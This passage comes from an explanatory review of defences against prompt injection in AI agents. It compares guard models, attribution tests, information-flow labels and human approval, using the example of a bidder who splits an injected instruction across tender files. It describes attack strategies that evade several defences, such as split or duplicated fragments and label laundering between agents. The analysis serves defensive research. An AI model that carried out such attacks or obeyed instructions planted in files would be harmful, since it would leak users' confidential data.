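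In practice, the false alarms would cluster, because each file belongs to 39 pairs and one oddly worded annex could trigger alarms in many of them. Checking pairs also doesn't cover an attack split across three files, and checking every group of three would take 9,880 comparisons. A developer could compare only files that share a detail, such as a mention of the evaluation coordinator, but an attacker could then describe the same person differently in each file.

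A single check over the whole folder avoids the multiplication because it gives only one verdict. A 1% false-alarm rate then means one false alarm per hundred folders, and the check covers attacks split into any number of parts. But 40 bids of 2,000 tokens each make 80,000 tokens, and the attack may be only two sentences. Biswas found that even a short stretch of coherent text sharply lowered one detector's scores. A larger model can read the whole folder, but it still has to connect the two sentences and recognise the result as harmful. The small reasoning model that Fu and colleagues examined often made the connection without recognising the harm. The false-alarm rate might also rise above 1%, since a longer text contains more that could look suspicious.

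### Checking each action against the session so far

A check just before an action only has to decide whether that action is acceptable given what came before. *StepGuard*, a small guard model with 4 billion parameters, does this. It receives the user's request, the available tools, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed tool call. If the agent opened the bid and the annex before proposing the email, that history includes both files.

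The researchers trained the guard model on generated sessions. Some were identical up to a chosen step, where one version took an unsafe action and the others refused it or found a safe alternative. This teaches the guard to judge the action itself, not just whether suspicious text appeared earlier. But the generator discarded any plan without exactly one designated unsafe step, so the training data may include few cases like the shared-folder leak, where the harm builds up over several ordinary actions.

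The table shows results with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent. AgentDyn is a second benchmark for agents that use tools.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, StepGuard | Utility, no guard | Utility, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

Each check took only about 0.6 seconds, and the checks made up 7% of the total time per task on AgentDojo. The guard was less accurate on 100 hand-labelled recorded sessions from a separate dataset, where it wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe sessions and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones. These verdicts covered whole sessions, so they do not give a false-alarm rate per action. The researchers also say they did not test longer workflows or adaptive attackers.

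### Removing one file at a time

*CausalArmor*, whose treatment of contaminated reasoning came up earlier, decides when to clean a file by estimating how much that file contributed to the proposed action. Kim and colleagues expect a user's request to be the main cause of a legitimate action, and a piece of outside text to be the main cause of an injected one. The defence works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message or writing a file. Searches and other read-only actions go ahead unchecked.
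2. A smaller model calculates how likely that action is with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn.
3. If any tool result contributed more than the user's request, another language model removes the instructions from that result.
4. The software blanks out the reasoning that followed the injection, and the agent chooses its action again.

For a proposed action Y, a context C and a piece of that context X, the contribution of X is

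Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

The defence flags a tool result S if Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin, normally zero. It also divides every score by the length of the proposed action, which does not change their order.

Kim and colleagues tested three wordings of the attacks in AgentDojo. The table gives the range of attack success across the three. Time is relative to the undefended agent on harmless tasks.

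| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22× |

With CausalArmor, the two stronger models completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than they did undefended, though the researchers describe utility as close to that of an undefended agent. In DoomArena, another benchmark, an attacker who could read the conversation and edit a shop's product database succeeded 88.9% of the time against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7% with CausalArmor. The attacker tailored its text to the conversation, but apparently not to CausalArmor's scores.

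The number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of files, not the number of pairs. For 40 files, the smaller model scores 42 versions of the context. Each version still contains almost the whole folder, so with 2,000-token bids the model would process about 3.3 million tokens per checked action. The times in the table come from tasks with far fewer tool results.

Kim and colleagues argue that CausalArmor also resists attacks split across several pieces of text. They say the parts that prepare an attack can be spread out, but the action usually depends on one decisive piece, which they call a "causal bottleneck". They support this with a case study of AgentDojo attacks that take several actions. In each of the three examples they list, a single injected instruction states the whole goal, so the attacks have several steps but are not spread across files. They accept that an attacker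 could in theory spread the influence so thinly that no piece crosses the threshold, and they leave tests on groups of pieces to future research.

### When both files are needed and when either is enough

Hypothetical figures show why the form of the split matters. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of emailing the bidder after reading two planted files. In the middle column, the agent needs both files to get the complete instruction, as with the bid and its annex. In the last column, each file contains the complete instruction.

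| Planted files left in the context | Chance of the email if both are needed | Chance of the email if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Only the first | 2% | 78% |
| Only the second | 2% | 78% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |

If both files are needed to trigger the email, removing either one almost stops it, and each file's contribution is ln(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7. If either file is enough on its own, removing one changes very little, and each contribution is ln(0.80/0.78) ≈ 0.03. Removing both would again give 3.7, but a test that removes one file at a time doesn't cover that case.

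The attack in *Divide and Inject* is designed to fit the first case, since neither fragment is allowed to contain the complete instruction. If the fragments were in separate files, a test that removed one file at a time would probably give both files high scores.

A file with a high score is not always flagged, because CausalArmor compares that score with the score of the user's request. If the agent would still send the email 40% of the time without the buyer's request, the request scores about 0.7 and the defence flags both files. But the bidder's attack relies on the buyer's task, since without the request there is no summary to send. If removing the request cut the chance of the email to 1%, the request would score 4.4, and the defence would flag neither file at its normal setting of τ. With a larger τ, it would flag both files but also clean more harmless ones.

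Duplicated instructions are easier for a per-file check to find, because each copy contains the whole attack. A per-file check and a removal test therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An attacker could get around both by splitting the instructions and duplicating each part, for example by planting the coordinator's address in two files and the sentence about summaries in two others. No file would then contain the whole attack, and removing any one of them would leave a working pair. The attacker would have to get text into four inputs, because every part would need a copy. In *InceptionRAG*, only the document with the false fact had extra copies, so removing the document that linked that fact to the question should still have revealed the attack.

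Removing files in pairs would expose two interchangeable files, but a folder of 40 files has 780 pairs to test, and the attacker can defeat the test by adding a third copy.

The same gap affects the mathematical guarantee in *CausalArmor*. Kim and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful action over a session is at most

T × M × e^−(β+γ),

where T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action once the cleaned text is taken out entirely, and γ is the further margin that cleaning provides. With ten steps, two harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 0.7%. The proof assumes that both margins are positive. If the defence never flags two interchangeable files, both stay in the context, the agent may prefer the harmful action, and β can be negative. The bound then offers no protection.

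### Planted documents that support the same false answer

The coordinated retrieval attacks described earlier often plant several documents that support the same false answer. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) tested a removal method on poisoned document collections and identified such redundancy as a serious problem for the method.

RAGuard first trains the retriever to rank poisoned documents lower. Its second layer generates an answer from all the retrieved documents, then generates another answer for each document with that document left out. A document scores highly if removing it changes the meaning of the answer or makes the model less uncertain, and the system discards the document with the highest score. With five retrieved documents, this takes six runs of the model instead of one. If the computer can process the five runs with a document left out as a batch, the delay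 is closer to that of two runs.

The researchers planted false documents in a dataset based on Natural Questions. With 10% of the material poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time against an ordinary retriever and 7.2% against the specially trained one. With the removal test, no attacks succeeded in any configuration they completed. Each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that an attacker could affect, so these zero rates are imprecise estimates. The researchers tested only false facts and explicitly excluded injected instructions.

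More importantly, the main experiments included at most one poisoned document among the five the model read. If two documents state the same false fact, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither stands out. Kumar and colleagues call this "the central known weakness" of removing documents in a single pass.

They propose repeating the process. After discarding the highest-scoring document, the system tests the remaining ones again and discards another if its score passes a stricter threshold, up to a set number of removals. The cost is at most one model run for each document present in each round, added up over the rounds, plus one. For two removals from five documents, that is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 runs. (The printed formula could also mean one extra run per round, which would make 11.)

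Repetition helps only if the first document removed is a planted one. If two of the five are planted and the scores do not separate them from the rest, a random first removal has a 40% chance of removing one of them. The real chance could be lower, because removing a genuine document with a unique fact can also change the answer, which Kumar and colleagues list as a cause of false alarms. They wrote code to test two to four coordinated documents but left the measurements to later work.

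### Keeping all the files but hiding the user's request

A defence can avoid having to find the right combination of files by keeping them all and removing the user's request instead. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reasoned that a hijacked agent acts on the injected text whatever its user asked for. Before each tool call goes ahead, their defence does the following:

1. It combines all the tool results so far into one block of text.
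2. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It runs the agent on this version and records any tool calls the agent proposes.
4. It compares the original tool call with all the calls recorded so far, because the two runs may reach the injected task at different times. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent.

On AgentDojo, MELON reduced average attack success from 16.1% to 0.2% on GPT-4o. Utility under attack fell from 69.1% to 58.8%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls. In Kim and colleagues' tests, harmless tasks took 2.2 to 2.3 times as long with MELON as with no defence.

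MELON stopped nine harmless tasks (9.3%) on GPT-4o. In each, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks, not detection errors. But MELON would also block a buyer's request that an agent follow the distribution rules in the tender papers.

Because MELON combines all the tool results, the second run contains both fragments of a divided instruction, and extra copies don't hide anything. A cue like the one in *Divide and Inject* might lead the agent to assemble the instruction in both runs, producing a match. The bid and its annex contain no such cue. In the second run, the agent has no request to compare bids for a buyer, so it may only summarise the files. The email would then appear only in the original run, and MELON would attribute it to the user's request. The same weakness could have helped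 the conditional attacks in Chang and colleagues' 40-case experiment, where MELON stopped none of the increase in attack success.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON. Of these, 48 aimed to influence the written reply, which involves no tool call to compare. In another ten, the original run reused information it had already collected, while the second run made a new call to fetch it. Long tasks with many files would give an agent more opportunities to reuse information.

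Zhu and colleagues also bound the error rate of a version that averages the verdicts from many neutral requests. In their example with 100 requests, the bound is about 0.03%. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, but all 100 runs would use the same files and the same model. If the bidder's attack depends on the buyer's request, all 100 runs could miss it.

### Weakening all the files at once

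He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, did the reverse. Their defence keeps the user's request and weakens any commands in the outside text:

1. The agent proposes a tool call based on the original text.
2. A second model rewrites every tool result. It turns structured data, such as a block that looks like a function call, into ordinary sentences, and turns commands addressed to the reader into reports of what the text states.
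3. The agent chooses again, with the same request and the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. If the original call does not reappear in a similar form, the defence blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The agent still works from the original text, so prices and dates that the rewriting distorts do not end up in the buyer's summary. GPT-4.1-mini completed 70.6% of harmless tasks under the normal arrangement and 61.8% when it worked from the rewritten text alone.

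On AgentDojo, none of four standard attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B with AttriGuard in place. The researchers had removed 62 of the benchmark's 944 cases because the attacker wanted only a false written answer or the user had told the agent to follow the outside text. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama. The average time per task under attack roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

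He and colleagues then tested 61 cases with an adaptive attacker who had a description of the defence and information about which calls it blocked. For this test, they used a stronger level of rewriting that also weakens reasons given for an action. The table shows attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
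| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |

AttriGuard's developers ran this comparison, and an attacker designed by someone else might find other weaknesses. But at 200 attempts, AttriGuard and MELON differ by 46 cases out of 61, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

AttriGuard rewrites all the files together, so it does not matter whether an instruction is in one file, two files or several copies. If the attack includes a cue, the rewriting should weaken that too. However, the defence depends on the attack containing a command to weaken. With the mildest level of rewriting, which changes only structured data and leaves direct commands unchanged, 12.2% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini.

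The bid and annex contain hardly anything for rewriting to weaken. The address and the rule about summaries would still be there afterwards, and an agent that had combined them the first time could well do so again. The attacks that got past AttriGuard were of this kind. All of them aimed to make the agent visit a certain website, and the attacker succeeded by replacing the command with a hint that more information was available there. Visiting the site then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task.

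### Which defences have faced a divided attack

*StepGuard*, *MELON* and *AttriGuard* mainly use standard benchmark injections that state the attacker's goal in full. He and colleagues allow for an attacker who places payloads in several tool results, but their main tests do not split a goal across those results. CausalArmor's case study covers several steps but only single payloads, and RAGuard has code for coordinated documents but no results. So there is no measured success rate for a truly multi-file attack against any of the five.

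The fragments in *Divide and Inject* would make a good first test, because the attack already works when they arrive in separate tool results. Researchers could test each defence against four versions of an attack with the same goal: a complete instruction in one file, the same instruction copied into two files, two fragments that are both needed, and two copies of each fragment. A fifth version, without the command to combine the fragments, would show whether the defences detect the combination itself or only that command. All five versions would need the same amount of filler and the same number of attempts.

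## Defences that limit what untrusted files can cause

A developer can assume that some file is hostile and restrict what any outside file can cause, rather than try to recognise attacks. Splitting an instruction across several files then gains the attacker nothing, provided that the system labels every file correctly and keeps those labels at each later step. The restrictions also stop the agent from doing some useful tasks, especially those that require it to act on what a file says.

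Anthropic describes the aim of these defences as capping an agent's "blast radius". *The Framing Gap* (2026) gives a reason to choose limits that don't depend on how an attack is worded. The model it tested ignored ten kinds of overt injection, but leaked a secret 52% of the time on average when the same request read like part of the task. A check on outgoing text stopped every attack in plain text, but a simple letter-substitution code got past it 33% of the time. Restricting output to a list of permitted destinations and separating the model that plans from the model that reads both remained effective, and neither depends on the attacker's wording.

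### CaMeL's plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, uses this split. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and how data passes between them. It never reads the files.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the data it retrieves in variables, whose contents the planning model can't see.
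3. When the program needs something from a file, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the file and returns a value, such as a price, but it has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call.

For the bid comparison, the program would open each bid, extract the supplier's name, price and delivery date, and write a summary. It would contain no email step, because the buyer didn't ask for one. The quarantined model might read the bid and the annex together and connect the address with the sentence about summaries, but it can only return a value. The bidder could get a wrong price or a strange sentence into the summary but could not add a step to the program.

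A file can still influence which of the program's existing steps run. If the program emails the buyer's manager about any price above a set limit, a bid with a price above that limit triggers the email.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. The table shows attack success over 949 cases per model. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL that also controls what agents pass to each other.

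| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark leaves little room for CaMeL to show an improvement. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better against the undefended models. But better wording can't change a program that the planning model wrote before the agent opened the file.

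CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points on the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw data that showed another step was needed. In Chang and colleagues' 40-case experiment, agents using CaMeL also failed to complete most of the users' tasks.

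### The label rule in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses its actions one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by its source and restricts what data with each label may influence.

Its central rule is that an output is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. If an output z draws on x and y, its label is

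ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U. FIDES doesn't try to work out which inputs really influenced a model's answer, so the rule covers everything the model received.

A second label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and the arguments of the call come from trusted data. Another allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can combine or relax these policies for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

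If the planner read every file directly, its context would soon become untrusted and the first policy would block most actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and lets the planner query a quarantined model about them. The planner can also open a variable, but its context counts as untrusted from then on.

### The bid and its annex under the label rule

Suppose the buyer's agent reads the bid and the annex directly and then proposes to email the summary to the bidder. The proposal draws on the buyer's trusted request and two untrusted files, so its label is T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U and the policy blocks it. The policy would also block the proposal if one file had contained the whole instruction, because T ⊔ U = U. More fragments or extra copies do not change the label, because any number of U's combine to U.

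In Spera's terms, the forbidden outcome now requires a trusted label, and no combination of untrusted files can supply one. The defence therefore doesn't depend on anyone recognising that the address and the sentence about summaries are parts of the same attack.

The reader labels are a second barrier. If only the buyer and the supplier who wrote a bid may read it, only the buyer may read a summary of all five bids, because no supplier may read every bid. A strict policy on outgoing data would block the email to the bidder even if the buyer had asked for it.

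This conclusion follows from the design, not from an experiment with divided attacks. Costa et al. and Peters-Gill et al. both used AgentDojo's standard injections.

### What the policies cost

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-4o. Without policies, the attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either.

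Two of the researchers' choices favoured this result. They marked as untrusted every type of data that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which types attackers would use. They also discounted three attacks that the benchmark had recorded as successful against FIDES, because they excluded attacks that the policy had blocked in practice, that it permitted, or that only changed text.

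The table shows the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see some data before deciding what to do.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
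| Tasks whose plan depends on data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The policies reduced the ordinary agent's task completion except in travel, and FIDES recovered much of that loss. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger model of the time, completion in travel rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the loss is probably smaller today.

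Some of the loss occurs because every output inherits the strictest label among its inputs, so restrictions spread as work proceeds. This is known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents, without running any language models. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely.

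*Sightline* (2026) describes a way to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs contributed to an output and keeping only their labels. In its AgentDojo test, a policy like that of FIDES let none of 34 attack calls through. But the method replaces a strict rule with an estimate, and it dropped the labels of a small share of attack inputs. An attack might be harder to trace if it were spread over many files that each contributed only a little to the output.

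### Wrong labels and lost labels

The rule gives no protection against a hostile file that is wrongly labelled as trusted. A company might trust every document from a colleague, including an annex the colleague forwarded from the bidder. An attack split across files needs more such errors than a single-file attack. If the system wrongly trusts the annex but not the bid, an email based on both is still untrusted. If each file independently had a 5% chance of being mislabelled, both would be mislabelled in 0.25% of cases. But two files from the same bidder would probably arrive by the same route, so the system would often label both correctly or both incorrectly.

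Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted once an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. These upgrades would make it useful again to split an attack across files, because the bid and the annex could each pass the classifier, and the system would then treat an email based on both as trusted.

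Whenever the agent writes a note or memory, such as the workspace note in CoordPoison or the stored instruction in Trojan Hippo, the system also has to give it the labels of everything in the agent's context at that point.

Labels can disappear between agents in the same way, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They tested three agents, all running CaMeL, by asking the coordinating agent to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants. A database agent returned records containing an injection, and the coordinator copied the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

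Every attack that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL followed this pattern. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by passing instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached to the data. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The software can still leave a value marked as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

### False facts in permitted actions

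A label records where a figure came from but not whether it is true. If a bid gives a false delivery date, the summary will repeat it without breaking any rule. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) explicitly excludes this problem from the scope of its defence, because normal tasks have to rely on facts in files.

False facts can do more damage when the user has asked for an action. For example, the buyer might want the summary emailed to the evaluation coordinator, but a file gives the bidder's address as the coordinator's. CaMeL's program would look up the address and then send the email, so it would run exactly as written and leak the prices to the bidder.

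Only a policy on the email can stop this. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such policies, so their near-zero success rates don't cover this case. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block emails to the bidder, but also to the real coordinator unless the buyer supplied the coordinator's address.

Using several files could still help the attacker, because a quarantined model that finds the same false address in three documents may be more likely to return it. In the retrieval experiments, coordinated documents similarly made false answers more convincing.

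A list of approved recipients limits an attacker's options but doesn't eliminate them all. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) considers such a list for AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list stops payments to any account that isn't on it, but it doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed company twice.

### Tasks that depend on what the files say

If the buyer tells the agent to follow the distribution rules in the tender papers, the agent's actions have to depend on those files. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are similar, and Costa and colleagues regard most of FIDES's failures on such tasks as intended behaviour.

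FIDES partly solves this by letting the quarantined model answer a question about the files with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list. A developer may let the planner act on the answer because it is too short to contain an instruction. For the tender papers, the options might be to send the summary to the buyer's manager or to nobody. The bidder could influence the choice but could not add itself as a recipient. This works only if someone can list the acceptable actions in advance. Costa and colleagues didn't include it in their AgentDojo tests.

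### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that an agent with all three can cause harm even while following its task. The simplest defence is to give an agent only the access its task requires, known as least privilege. An agent that compares bids doesn't need an email tool, and without one it can't email the prices to the bidder, however the attacker splits the instruction across files or steps.

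When an agent needs email, allowing or blocking the whole tool is a crude control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system allows email, an injection can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Checks on each call, such as CaMeL's, are more precise because they account for where the data came from.

Permissions can also change during a task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection might use by the time the agent first encounters untrusted content, and returns them only in a new session. This confines the agent equally well however many files are hostile. However, an instruction stored in memory could take effect in the new session. In another of the paper's cases, an injection got the agent to change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied, so the agent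 must not be able to edit its own restrictions.

Limits on individual tools don't control what an agent can do by combining them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts to infer relationships that no single source discloses. Damianakis and Psounis similarly warn that data flows that CaMeL permits individually may be unsafe together. In the shared-folder leak, individually permitted data flows also become unsafe when combined.

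CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan against a set of rules before any of it runs. One rule in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. A similar rule could stop the buyer's agent from sharing a folder with bidders once the folder contains the comparison, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that rule. The check also blocks some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

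*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect harmful combinations while the agent is working. In the paper's example, a maintenance guide tells the agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, where an outsider can read it. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's secret credential. AGATE records where data came from and checks the data before it leaves the system. It also asks for approval again when an agent repeats an operation on the same target, which should catch a second payment to a listed company.

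AGATE is meant to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides the harm into steps, but the researchers have not shown that it does. It recognises data by matching copied text, and one attack got past it by rewriting a parameter. AGATE also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

### What a person can judge

Many agents ask a person to approve consequential actions, but frequent requests can lead people to approve without careful thought. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the system then has to ask only about actions that fail a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured this reduction on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. Across the tasks it completed, an agent without labels needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, compared with 18.8 for FIDES,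 which uses labels.

PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. It completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels. The PRUDENTIA study did not test how well people judge approval requests, and assumed that they would stop every consequential action caused by an injection.

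A divided attack makes that assumption doubtful. If the agent asks the buyer to approve sending the summary to the evaluation coordinator, the request looks reasonable. To see the problem, the buyer would have to know that the address came from one supplier's bid, that the instruction to send the summary came from the same supplier's annex, and that the summary contains other suppliers' prices. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and sources in approval requests but leave the design to future work. With reader labels, the request could also include a warning that the recipient is not allowed to read four of the five bids.

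PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse a file, after which the system treats it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the user then checks each file separately. The buyer might find nothing wrong with the bid or the annex, endorse both, and never be asked about the email. Chang and colleagues add that such a review works only if the person can see everything the agent received, including hidden text.

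### When a filter is enough

Restrictions do little to reduce an agent's usefulness when the user's request already determines the steps. On WASP, a benchmark of browsing tasks, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent on all four models tested. The tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text. A plain bid comparison is similar, but restrictions would make an agent much less useful if it had to carry out instructions in the tender papers.

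If an agent can only show its user a summary, labels add little protection, because the main danger is a false or slanted answer. A filter on incoming files is cheaper and at least removes many obvious injections. Suppose one folder in 1,000 contains an attack, the filter misses half of them, and each bad summary costs €200 to correct. The expected loss is €0.10 per folder, which would hardly justify a system that leaves a fifth of its users' tasks unfinished. If the agent can also send email, and a leak of every supplier's prices would cost €500,000, the expected loss with the same filter rises to €250 per folder, and the unfinished tasks may be worth accepting.
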